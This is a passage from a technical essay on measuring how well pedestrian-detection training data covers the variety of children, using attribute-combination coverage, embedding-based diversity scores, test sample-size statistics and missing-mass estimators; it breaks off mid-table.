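Two datasets can both meet a minimum count for every combination and still differ greatly in how often each combination occurs. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended the coverage measures to include these frequencies. But more even frequencies may not make a model better. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, that skewed frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not necessarily cancel the effect.

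### Finding the widest gaps

A recording team can't work out what to film from a coverage score, and a list of 3,000 empty cells is too long to be useful. Asudeh and colleagues look for the most general patterns that have too few examples. In a pattern, each of the six attributes either has a value or is left open, so there are 5 × 6 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 14,400 patterns. A pattern with too few examples is uncovered, and it is maximal if every pattern made by opening one of its fixed attributes is covered.

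The three children make a small example. Posture, light and visibility have 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 patterns, and 36 of them have fewer than 30 frames. All 36 involve crouching, sitting, lying or a wheelchair. Only four are maximal:

- crouching, any light, any visibility
- sitting, any light, any visibility
- lying, any light, any visibility
- in a wheelchair, any light, any visibility

If the minimum rises to 31 frames, partly hidden children at night, in any posture, become a fifth gap because only 30 frames show them. Neither of the more general patterns is a gap, since 100 frames are at night and 300 show a partly hidden child.

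A top-down search starts with all the frames and fixes one attribute at a time. When it finds no crouching children, it can skip crouching children at night and every other more specific pattern, so one count is enough for nine patterns. A bottom-up search starts with the individual cells and adds up their counts, which works well if most of the cells are full. Asudeh and colleagues also designed a third method, DeepDiver, which fixes attributes until it reaches a gap, then removes them to find the most general version of that gap. It can skip every pattern that is more general or more specific than the one it found.

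Any of these methods would work for 14,400 patterns. With dozens of attributes, the search can become impractical because the number of maximal gaps can grow exponentially. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a minimum of 50 listings per pattern, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal gaps. Most involved five or six attributes, fewer than forty involved two, and only one involved a single attribute. A team can reasonably start with the widest gaps, which involve the fewest attributes, and leave many of the narrow ones.

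Checking attributes one at a time would miss most gaps. In a US dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records, every value of sex, age, race and marital status had at least ten records, but there were still 65 maximal gaps among combinations of these values. Of these gaps, 19 involved just two attributes. For example, only two records were of widowed Hispanic people.

The search results also help with planning, since one new example can fill several gaps. The dataset of three children lacks 16 pairs, which combine each of the four missing postures with day, night, fully visible and partly hidden. For each posture, the team can film fully visible children by day and partly hidden ones at night. These eight kinds of example cover all 16 pairs, although they fill only eight of the dataset's 16 empty cells. If each pair needs at least 30 examples, the team needs 240 in total.

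Asudeh and colleagues worked with tables that already listed everyone's attributes, but images usually come without such a table. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) presents a way to find out, with as few crowd-worker tasks as possible, whether a demographic group reaches the minimum. *Chameleon* (2024) applies the same patterns to datasets that include images and gives 50 as an example minimum.

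### Comparing training data with field data

Everything so far requires a list of possible combinations. Cody and Freeman report that critics of earlier coverage measures objected to this, because most combinations on such a list never occur naturally. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. Their measure is called set-difference coverage. For training data A and field data B, it is

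set-difference coverage = |Bᵗ \ Aᵗ| / |Bᵗ|,

which is the share of the combinations in B that never appear in A. Despite the name, a low score is good. Zero means that the training data contains every combination in the field data, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

Suppose a detector was trained on the thousand frames of three children, and a car in service records a fully visible child crouching in daylight. The new recording contains three pairs: crouching and day, crouching and fully visible, and day and fully visible. The training data lacks the first two, so the score is 2/3. If the datasets are swapped, seven of the eight pairs in the training data are missing from the new recording, so the score is 7/8. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore say which dataset's pairs they counted and which dataset they checked them against.

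Comparing a dataset with field data avoids having to decide which combinations are possible, since every combination in the recordings has occurred. But the comparison can reveal that a combination is missing from the dataset only if it appears in the field data. The field data must also be labeled, and a child whom the car's detector missed may never receive a label, which would hide the most important gaps.

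The basic measure also does not account for how often a combination occurs. A single crouching child in the training data removes the pair "child, crouching" from the difference, even if 5% of the children in the field recordings are crouching. Comparing frequencies would reveal this mismatch. Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, consider that approach promising for building datasets and validating models.

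### Situation coverage and safety requirements

Situation coverage, which Alexander and colleagues proposed for robots, arranges external conditions such as lighting, obstacles and people in a grid. Coverage is counted as it is for a dataset, except that tests of the robot fill the cells.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses the grid to write safety requirements. It starts from a published list of thirty things that can degrade a car camera's images. Experts choose the relevant ones, give each a few states, such as no, low or high scratching of the lens, and note which ones depend on each other. Each row of the resulting grid is a set of conditions in which the perception system must still work. One requirement is that, from 50 metres away, the system must correctly locate pedestrians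 on or near a crossing under all the conditions in a given row.

One approach uses separate grids for five groups of causes, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. The 108-row grid, for wear and misuse, would have 144 rows, but dependencies remove 36. Separate grids keep the total at 252 rows, whereas combining all five would give more than 80 million. However, scratches and low light are in different grids, so no row combines a scratched lens with a dark street.

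Their position paper reports no experiments, and the requirement treats all pedestrians alike. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a child 1.0 m tall is 40 pixels high at 50 metres, while an adult 1.75 m tall is 70. A detector could easily meet the requirement for adults but fail it for small children. Crossing the 108 rows for wear and misuse with the 3,600 cells for children would give 388,800 combinations, so even here engineers would probably have to settle for covering pairs or triples of attributes.

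### Where counting breaks down

Merging attribute values into coarser ones can raise any of these scores. Imagine a dataset that contains every possible pair except those with a lying child or a child in a wheelchair. It covers 200 of 237 pairs, or 84%. If someone merges crouching, sitting, lying and wheelchair use into "not upright", only 181 pairs are possible and the dataset covers them all, so its score rises to 100% even though it still has no children in wheelchairs. A team should choose the values before it looks at the counts, and report any later changes together with the score under the old values.

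Leaving an attribute off the list causes a similar problem. Twenty-five children could fill all 238 pairs even if they all face the camera. If the team adds orientation, with the values front, side and back, the total rises to 310 pairs. The same children fill 262 of these, so coverage drops to 85%.

Once a team realizes that an attribute is missing, adding it doesn't have to require many new tests. Gladisch and colleagues had 420 tests for a model of roads and lanes when they added road friction, with four values. They needed 63 new tests if every earlier test had normal friction, but usually none if they gave the earlier tests random friction values. Similarly, a team that films children from many directions may find most of the new pairs already covered when it adds orientation.

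Listing more attributes doesn't show how much the children within one cell differ. The cell "young child, crouching, bulky clothes, fully visible, day, 90 pixels or more" could contain a girl in a red snowsuit tying her shoelace or a boy in a rain cape reaching under a car for a ball. Counting different children instead of frames doesn't fully solve this, because thirty children from one nursery school might all wear the same yellow vest. Adding attributes for vests, hoods and the angle of the back would multiply the number of cells each time.

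## Can a neural network's own features measure variety?

The girl in the red snowsuit and the boy in the rain cape fall in the same cell, but a neural network will usually turn their pictures into two different lists of numbers, called embeddings. If similar children get similar embeddings, a team can measure variety by the distances between embeddings, without deciding in advance whether hoods or vests should be attributes.

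Software first crops each person out of the recordings. An encoder, a network already trained on another task, then converts each crop into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Each embedding is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the team calculates how well the dataset's points fill the space. The choice of encoder and the choice of formula can each change the result a great deal.

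### Seven children on a line

For simplicity, suppose that an embedding is a single number. A dataset contains three upright children, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4. A car in service has recorded two other upright children, at 1 and 3, and two crouching children, at 10 and 11.

The simplest measure is the distance from a new child x to the nearest child in the dataset:

d(x) = smallest |x − xᵢ| over all children xᵢ in the dataset.

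For the four new children, the distances are 1, 1, 6 and 7. A large distance suggests that the child is unlike any in the dataset. Adding copies of a child already in the dataset changes none of the distances.

The largest of these distances, here 7, is the covering radius. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use it to choose which images people should label. They look for a core-set, a small labelled subset that can stand in for the whole collection. Under certain assumptions, including that the network makes no errors on the labelled images, they prove that its average error on the whole collection is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the collection grows. Another label therefore improves this guarantee only if it reduces the radius. Labelling a hundred more frames of the child at 2 would leave the radius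 at 7, while labelling the child at 11 would reduce it to 1.

Finding the best subset is computationally hard, so they start from the simple rule of repeatedly labelling the image furthest from everything labelled so far. This rule is sensitive to outliers. If someone has mislabelled a litter bin as a child and its embedding is at 20, the team will label the bin before either crouching child. *Density Matters* (2023) criticises a later version of the method for relying on extreme points.

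### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Another family of measures compares two sets of points. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, use it to compare computer-generated images with real ones, but a team can equally compare its dataset with field recordings. Around each point, draw a ball that just reaches the point's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Then

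- precision is the share of dataset children who lie in at least one field ball;
- recall is the share of field children who lie in at least one dataset ball;
- density is the average number of field balls that contain a dataset child, divided by k;
- coverage is the share of field balls that contain at least one dataset child.

This "coverage" is a share of recorded children, not of cells. With k = 1, the first row below shows the result for the seven children, and the other rows show results for altered versions of the dataset.

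| Dataset | Covering radius | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children at 0, 2 and 4 | 7 | 100% | 50% | 1.33 | 50% |
| The same, with every image copied once | 7 | 100% | 0% | 1.33 | 50% |
| The same three, plus a mislabelled bin at 20 | 7 | 75% | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| The same three, plus a crouching child at 10.5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | 100% |

Recall is misleading here. Copying every image shrinks the dataset's balls to nothing, so recall falls to zero. Adding the bin creates a huge ball that contains both crouching children, so recall rises to 100%, the same as when the team adds a real crouching child. Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage partly to avoid this problem. When they added distorted images to sets of generated images, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. They also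 proposed density as a more robust form of precision, but *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds it unreliable for large samples.

Coverage is unreliable for small samples. Two samples of three and four children from the same traffic would score 50% on average, so we can't conclude anything from the 50% in the first row alone. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 images in each set and k = 5, for which two matching sets score about 97%. Near-copies in the field recordings also lower coverage. If the recordings include six nearly identical frames of each child, each frame's five nearest neighbours show the same child, so the balls become tiny and even a varied dataset will score badly.

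Rare groups barely affect the coverage score. If ten of 10,000 children in the field recordings use wheelchairs, a dataset with no wheelchair users loses at most 0.1 percentage points of coverage. A team that cares about rare groups of children should look at the list of uncovered children as well as the score.

### The effective number of children

The Vendi score needs no field recordings. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers measure the diversity of a forest by the effective number of species. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two completely different ones. The similarities between all n items form a table K, and

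Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to 1 and describe how the set is spread over independent kinds of variation. If all the items are completely different, the score is n, and if they are all the same, it is 1. Two children with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

If frames of the same child count as identical and different children as completely different, a thousand frames divided equally among three children score 3. Copying every frame ten times leaves the score at 3. But uneven duplication lowers the score. If one child appears in 900 frames and the other two in 50 each, the score is about 1.5.

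The same property makes the score a poor alarm for rare children. With 999 identical frames of an upright child and one of a wheelchair user, it is 1.008, hardly more than with no wheelchair user at all. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of scores with an adjustable order q:

score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Small orders give more weight to rare items. At q = 0.1, the wheelchair user raises the score from 1 to 1.57. An infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates, and the paper recommends using it to look for them.

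Sampling the data to limit computation can also hide rare children. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) calculates the Vendi score on only 10% of the data for this reason. If a dataset has five wheelchair users, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of them. Friedman and Dieng describe a shortcut for embeddings with far fewer dimensions than the dataset has items, which may make sampling unnecessary.

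*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 21 formulas for variety respond to the number of categories, to how evenly items are spread over them, and to how different the categories are. Several did better on all three than the most common formula, the average distance between pairs. Graph entropy did best overall. The tests used text and simulated points, so the ranking may not hold for pictures of people. The software package *emb-diversity* (2026) includes many of these formulas, so a team can at least check whether its conclusion depends on which one it uses.

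### Waymo's search for rare road users

The best-known use of such features in driving comes from Waymo. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, wanted to find unusual members of ordinary classes, such as pedestrians in Halloween costumes, in recordings that nobody had labelled. They took the features that a lidar detector had computed inside each of its predicted boxes and compressed them to ten numbers. They then trained a normalizing flow, a network that converts the features x into points z with a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because the conversion is reversible, it gives a probability density for each object:

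log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

The last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x. An object's rareness is −log p(x).

On the Waymo Open Dataset, the detector found fewer of the objects that the flow rated as rarer. The vehicle examples it rated rarest included flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also boxes that annotators had drawn by mistake.

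Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects, which have few similar examples in the training data, from hard ones, such as a car almost entirely hidden behind a truck, of which the sensors have recorded too little. More training examples should help with rare objects but may not help with hard ones. Five detectors trained from different starting points tend to give different outputs for both kinds, so Jiang and colleagues discarded objects that had few laser points or were more than 50 metres away, to leave mainly the rare ones.

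They tested this by counting large vehicles, which are rare in the dataset, among the objects each method selected. Large vehicles made up 2.6% of the objects selected at random, 13.7% of those selected by disagreement between detectors, and 24.6% of those selected by disagreement after hard objects were discarded. For the flow, the share was 30.6%, or 31.9% when they also discarded hard objects.

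The main experiment started with labels for 10% of the training recordings. People then labelled about 3% of the remaining vehicles, chosen by rareness, and software labelled the rest. Average precision for large vehicles was 57.1, compared with 43.6 when software labelled all the remaining vehicles and 60.2 when people labelled everything. When people labelled 6% instead of 3%, the detector matched the result from full human labelling. Choosing the vehicles that the detector got wrong did not help, because most of them were hard to detect.

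The results for pedestrians are in the supplement and are much less encouraging.

| Labels by people | All pedestrians | Rarest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.7 | 11.1 |
| 10%, plus a random 10% of the other pedestrians | 70.5 | 3.8 |
| 10%, plus the rarest suitable 10% of the others | 72.9 | 6.0 |

Selecting rare pedestrians raised the detector's score on the rarest 5% by more than half, but only to 6.0. Even with every label, the detector scored only 11.1. Jiang and colleagues used the flow itself to define the rarest 5%, so this group may include labelling mistakes, and they do not report how many were children or wheelchair users.

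The method could overlook children in two ways. It scores only objects that the detector has found, so a child the detector misses can't be chosen for labelling. It also filters out hard objects, and because a child returns fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance, the filter will discard some children when it would have kept an adult.

### Corner cases as empty space

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) later used general-purpose encoders instead of the detector's own features. They combined four large image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with five ways of measuring how typical an image is of the training data. These encoders recognised unusual images better than the existing methods tested. When Keser and colleagues discarded the images that looked least typical, a network that labels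 every pixel did noticeably better on the rest. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, however, they scored whole street scenes rather than individual road users.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, turn the idea into a definition. Engineers usually describe a corner case by example, such as a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car. Schmidt and colleagues instead call an observation x with label y a corner case if

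P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. By this definition, a child running out from behind a car may be dangerous without being a corner case for the detector, if the training data contains many such children. Adding similar examples to the training data also means that a corner case stops being one. But some threshold has to say how close to zero is close enough.

They divide corner cases into two kinds. A semantic corner case is something unfamiliar in an otherwise familiar scene, with a label that is almost absent from the training data. A covariate corner case has familiar labels, but the whole image is unusual, for example because of fog. If the only label is "person", a crouching child on an ordinary street fits neither kind well, because both the label and the image as a whole are common. A label such as "crouching child" would make the child a semantic corner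 case, but then someone has to list postures again.

Most of their experiments concern whole images. They averaged a network's features over each image, then scored the image either by its distance to the 50th-nearest image in Cityscapes or by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the features. They report how often an unusual image scores as more unusual than an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. Both methods reached about 99% or more for Indian streets, A2D2, artificial rain, and a set of images with real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Artificial fog was harder, at about 85%.

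The fog results suggest that the distances can correlate with real difficulty. With the lightest fog, the mixture method scored 68%, and a network that labels every pixel scored 75.8 out of 100. With the thickest fog, the method's score rose to 98.5% and the network's fell to 68.5. The comparison covers only three strengths of fog, so it is a weak test of the correlation.

Averaging over an image would probably hide a single child, because a child whose box is 50 by 20 pixels takes up only about 0.05% of a Cityscapes image. For unfamiliar objects, Schmidt and colleagues use separate networks that evaluate individual pixels. Their examples are a frisbee and a bear.

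Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent whole traffic situations as graphs instead of pictures. Each road user is a node, and the links record who is following, beside or opposite whom. A network turns each graph into an embedding of 192 numbers, which they use only for plots and for finding similar scenes, such as the simulated scene most similar to a real one. The coverage figure they report, 62%, comes from 18 hand-written traffic patterns instead. A node's type can be "pedestrian" but not "child", so a scene with a child gets the same embedding as one with an adult who moves in the same way.

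### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test set activates strongly, also uses a network's internal numbers. After *DeepXplore*, researchers counted combinations inside networks, much as testers count pairs of attribute values. According to Cody and Freeman, the results were mixed and drew heavy criticism. Critics noted that many of the possible combinations can be considered adversarial, meaning they come from inputs designed to fool the network. A team could therefore raise the score with images that no camera would record.

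Neuron coverage has a more basic weakness as a measure of variety among children. Suppose one neuron responds to wheels and another to a seated person. If the dataset already has a photograph of a bicycle and one of an adult on a bench, both neurons have been activated, and adding a photograph of a wheelchair user would not raise the score. Counting pairs of neurons that activate together would help here, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. The studies that found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and misclassified natural images are a good reason not to use it to decide when testing is finished.

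As a compromise, Cody and Freeman trained an algorithm to move examples of different classes further apart, cut each dimension of the resulting space into five ranges, and counted combinations of ranges. They tested whether these counts separated correctly classified examples from misclassified ones better than counts on the original data did. In 18 comparisons on six tables of data, such as measurements of wines and rice grains, the learned space was better in ten, no different in five and worse in three. For each comparison, they reported the best of three algorithms, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would if a team had to choose one in advance.

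### When the encoder puts different children together

An encoder trained on few children may give similar embeddings to children who look quite different. If the encoder had placed the two crouching children at 2.5 and 3.5 instead of 10 and 11, the covering radius would be 1 instead of 7, and the dataset would appear to cover the variety of children well even with no crouching children in it.

Using an encoder trained on far more images probably helps, but its embeddings still might not reflect the differences a team cares about. *MASCOT* (2026), which compares ways of retrieving varied sets of images, calculates the Vendi score on both image embeddings and metadata. The embedding score was nearly the same for every method, and on some tasks almost all the difference between methods came from the metadata score.

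Similarity between whole scenes is even less reliable for this purpose. *Drive-P2D* (2026) removes near-duplicate driving images by comparing embeddings of the whole image and treating a similarity above 0.9 as too close. This is a sensible way to avoid keeping many frames of one street, but two frames that differ only in whether a small child is standing at the kerb might well exceed 0.9, and the filter could remove the one with the child.

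Changing the encoder can greatly change a score. Naeem and colleagues compared real and computer-generated recordings of spoken digits, which they had converted into pictures. Coverage was 2% with an encoder trained on photographs and 65% with an untrained encoder. They considered 65% more sensible because the generated recordings included a variety of digits. Pictures of children are much closer to ordinary photographs, so the effect should be smaller for them.

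The choice of formula matters too. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) builds ten sets of coloured handwritten digits, ranging from one digit to all ten. The Vendi score's correlation with the number of digits was only 0.37 with one encoder and 0.22 with another, while three other measures, including the paper's own, reached at least 0.90. Friedman and Dieng had found that the Vendi score follows the number of classes better than average dissimilarity does, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

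Rankings may depend less on the choice of encoder than the scores do. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used the Vendi score to rank methods of generating text, and repeated the ranking with five encoders. The average rank correlation with the main encoder was 0.93. If this also holds for images, a team could use embeddings to decide which of two datasets is more varied, but not whether either is varied enough.

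### Variety of what?

It may not be possible to measure variety without naming attributes. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. They built the sets so that they knew the right answer for one attribute, such as the type of chair. With sets of four images, people gave that answer 30% of the time when the attribute wasn't named, which is no better than chance, and 82.5% of the time when it was. With sets of eight, naming the attribute raised accuracy from 27% to 53%, and asking people to count the different types first raised it to 78%.

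They then used human judgements of named attributes to test the Vendi score. With a suitable encoder, the score agreed with people about 65% of the time, or 80% when the sets came from image generators that differed more. The images showed objects such as apples, trees and coffee cups, so agreement could be higher or lower for images of children. Some of the encoders also accept an attribute's name as text, so a team could use them to measure variety in posture specifically, but it would again need a list of attributes.

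Distances in these spaces also have no units. If the encoder multiplied every embedding by ten, the covering radius for the seven children would rise from 7 to 70, even though the children hadn't changed. Coverage would stay at 50% because the balls would grow too, but coverage depends on field recordings, which may also lack wheelchair users. The Vendi score isn't a literal count of different things either. Friedman and Dieng calculated scores of 9.0 for a large collection of bedroom photographs and 15.1 for one of cats, and neither is a plausible number of different bedrooms or cats.

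Nobody knows which embeddings are possible for children, either. Children bending down might fall in the empty stretch between 4 and 10, while an embedding of 15 might be impossible for any child. With attributes, a team can rule out a cell by writing down why that combination is impossible. An empty region of an embedding space has no description, so the team can't tell whether to send out a recording car.

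A team that has labelled some attributes can check an encoder before relying on it. It could remove every wheelchair user from a copy of the dataset and measure the distance in feature space from each removed person to the nearest remaining person. If these distances are no larger than those between other people and their nearest neighbours, the encoder can't be used to detect that wheelchair users are missing. If the encoder passes such tests, the team could use it to measure variety within a cell, such as crouching children in bulky clothes. If most of the thirty children in that cell wore the same yellow vest, the small distances between them would reveal the repetition, even though nobody had labelled vests.

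## How many different children are enough?

The minimum of 30 examples per cell is only a rule of thumb, and a team can replace it with a calculation once it knows what it wants to find out. The number of examples needed to measure how often a detector misses crouching children depends on the miss rate the team will accept. The team has to use the children it has already recorded to estimate how likely a car is to meet a type of child missing from the dataset.

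### No misses among 300 children

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all crouching children, and a team tests it on n of them, chosen at random. If the results are independent, the chance that the detector finds every child is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, this chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and it is lower for higher miss rates. A team that sees no misses among 300 children can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%.

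For other numbers, set the chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect, provided there were more than 30 participants. Detecting all of 30 crouching children would only show that the miss rate is below about 10%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 460 children with no misses.

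A good detector can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 children. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but requires more children.

| Misses allowed | Children needed to show a miss rate of at most 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
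| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The six-attribute scheme has 25 combinations of posture and clothing, so 300 examples of every pair of values would require at least 25 × 300 = 7,500 children. To have 300 examples in each of the 3,600 cells, a dataset would need 1.08 million. Li and colleagues labelled 591 children, enough for only one combination of posture and clothing.

The same child can count in more than one cell. As the car approaches a child from 80 metres away, the child passes through all three bands of pixel height. If every child did so, 360,000 children would be enough for all the cells.

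Testing many pairs also makes it likely that some will look safer than they are by chance. If the detector's true miss rate were 1% for all 238 pairs, about 12 of them would still show no misses among 300 children. To keep the chance of even one such result below 5%, a team would need about 840 children per pair, or at least 21,000 in total.

A team that only cares about the average child needs far fewer. If it picks 300 children at random from the traffic in its operational design domain (ODD) and the detector finds them all, the 1% bound applies to all children there as a group, including types missing from the sample. But the detector could miss every child in a wheelchair and still pass, because far fewer than one child in 100 uses a wheelchair.

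All these numbers are for testing. Training has no equally simple formula, because the number of examples a detector needs depends on how well it generalises from the children in its training data to others.

### Seventy-one children at night

Few detectors come close to a 1% miss rate on single images, so a team will often want to know how precise an estimate of a much higher rate is. In tests by Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 24 of the 71 children at night (33.8%).

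With so few children, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 24% to 45%. (This is the Wilson interval, which works better for small groups than the usual plus-or-minus formula.) The same detector missed 7.3% of roughly 5,100 adults at night, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Seventy-one children are enough to show that a detector is bad. PRNet missed 66 of them, and the lower end of the interval for its miss rate is 85%. But 71 are too few to show that a detector is very good, because one that found them all could still have a miss rate as high as about 4%.

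Estimating a miss rate near 30% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 320 different children. Halving that margin takes four times as many.

### Why ten frames are not ten children

These intervals assume that each result is independent of the others, but results for frames of the same child tend to agree. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with

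effective number = frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of frames per child and r is the correlation between results for the same child. If r is 0, every frame counts fully, and if r is 1, each child counts once. Suppose a team has 300 frames showing 30 children ten times each, and r is 0.5. The effective number is 300 / 5.5, or about 55, so a test with no misses would bound the miss rate at roughly 5% instead of 1%.

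Recording more frames of the same children soon stops helping, because the effective number of frames can't exceed the number of children divided by r. For the thousand frames of three children, with r = 0.5, the effective number is about six.

A simple solution is to score each child once per slice, for example by whether the detector found the child in time for the car to stop. Even then, children from the same nursery school may not be independent examples, so a cautious team would also count how many places and days its examples come from.

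### Too few children or a weak detector?

A high miss rate in a small slice could be bad luck, and a low one could be good luck. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, propose a rule for deciding. They accept a model in a region of the ODD if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α.

Here o is the region, such as crouching children at night, s is the model's performance there, τ is the target, and α is the risk the team will tolerate of wrongly accepting the model. The team estimates the probability with Bayesian statistics, starting from a range of possible performance levels and updating it with the test results.

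Suppose s is the share of children found, the target is 90%, and α is 5%. If the team starts by treating every value of s as equally likely, some possible test results look like this:

| Children tested | Missed | Probability that the detector finds at least 90% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69% | too little data |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | too little data |
| 28 | 0 | 95% | accepted |
| 71 | 24 | almost 0% | confirmed weakness |
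| 300 | 15 | over 99% | accepted |

The detector fails when tested on ten children, even though it finds them all, but passes when tested on 300, even though it misses 15. Moustafa and colleagues call a failure caused by too little evidence a data gap, and a clear failure a confirmed performance gap. A data gap calls for testing on more children, while a confirmed performance gap calls for different training data or a different model. The researchers also separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that would remain, such as when an image is too dark or noisy for anyone to be sure what it shows.

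The team still has to choose τ and α, and the rule applies only to regions that someone has listed.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Biologists face a similar problem when they catch animals and want to know how many species they have missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the species they had seen only rarely to learn about those they had not seen. Efron and Thisted later took the same approach to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating each word as a species.

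The missing mass is the probability that the next example belongs to a type not yet seen. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, compare it to drawing coloured balls from an urn and asking how likely the next ball is to have a new colour. The standard estimate, which Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of examples.

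This works because we can treat a child removed at random from the sample as the next child we meet. That child's type would be new only if no other child in the sample shared it, which is true of f₁ of the n children.

Suppose a team records 1,000 different children at random and sorts them by apparent age, clothing, lighting and how much of the child is visible. The team sees 130 of the 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 possible types, including 30 that appear only once. The estimated missing mass, which is the share of children the car meets next who will be of a new type, is therefore 30 / 1,000 = 3%. Even if the detector missed all of these children, they would add at most 3 percentage points to its overall miss rate.

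The estimate has a margin of error too. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n, or a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 children. A standard approximation for this particular sample gives an error of about 0.8 points. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to find formulas with a mean squared error about 20% lower.

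Very small missing masses are the hardest to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no formula keeps the relative error small for every possible distribution. An estimate of 0.01% could therefore be several times too low, which matters if the children missing from the dataset are the ones a detector can't recognise.

### How many types are still missing?

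The Chao1 estimator gives the number of types instead of their probability:

total types ≈ types seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. For the 1,000 children, this is 130 + 900 / 30 = 160, so about 30 types are still missing. Together they make up about 3% of children, or 0.1% each on average.

Chao1 is a lower bound, and it can be far too low. If 50 common types together account for 99% of children and 1,000 rare types share the remaining 1%, a sample of 1,000 children would typically include all 50 common types and ten rare ones, each seen once. The estimated missing mass would be 1%, which is almost exactly right. But no type would have appeared exactly twice, so the Chao1 formula would divide by zero. A common variant that avoids this gives 105 types, when there are 1,050.

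An accumulation curve shows how the number of types grows as a team records more children. If there are K equally common types, the expected number seen after n children is

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n).

With K = 100, a team would see about 63 types after 100 children, 95 after 300 and 99 after 500, so the curve soon flattens. With the 1,000 rare types, the curve would rise from 60 types after 1,000 children to about 145 after 10,000 and 680 after 100,000. This curve also looks almost flat at the start, because each additional 100 children add only about one new type.

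A team can predict the next part of the curve with the Good–Toulmin estimator, one of the methods listed in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026). If the sample grows by a fraction t, the expected number of new types is f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ and so on. In the example with 130 types, adding 500 children makes t equal to 0.5, and the formula gives about 12 new types. The formula becomes unstable when the enlarged sample is more than twice the size of the original.

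Researchers have drawn similar curves for driving data and met the same difficulty. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews a method that counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recordings. The count can't be turned into a percentage because nobody knows the level at which it will stop rising. Another method does produce a percentage, but the result depends on the shape assumed for the curve.

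### The answer depends on the types

The missing mass can be anything from 0% to 100% for the same children, depending on how finely the team defines types. For the 1,000 children, it might look like this:

| Types defined by | Types seen | Seen once | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.2% |
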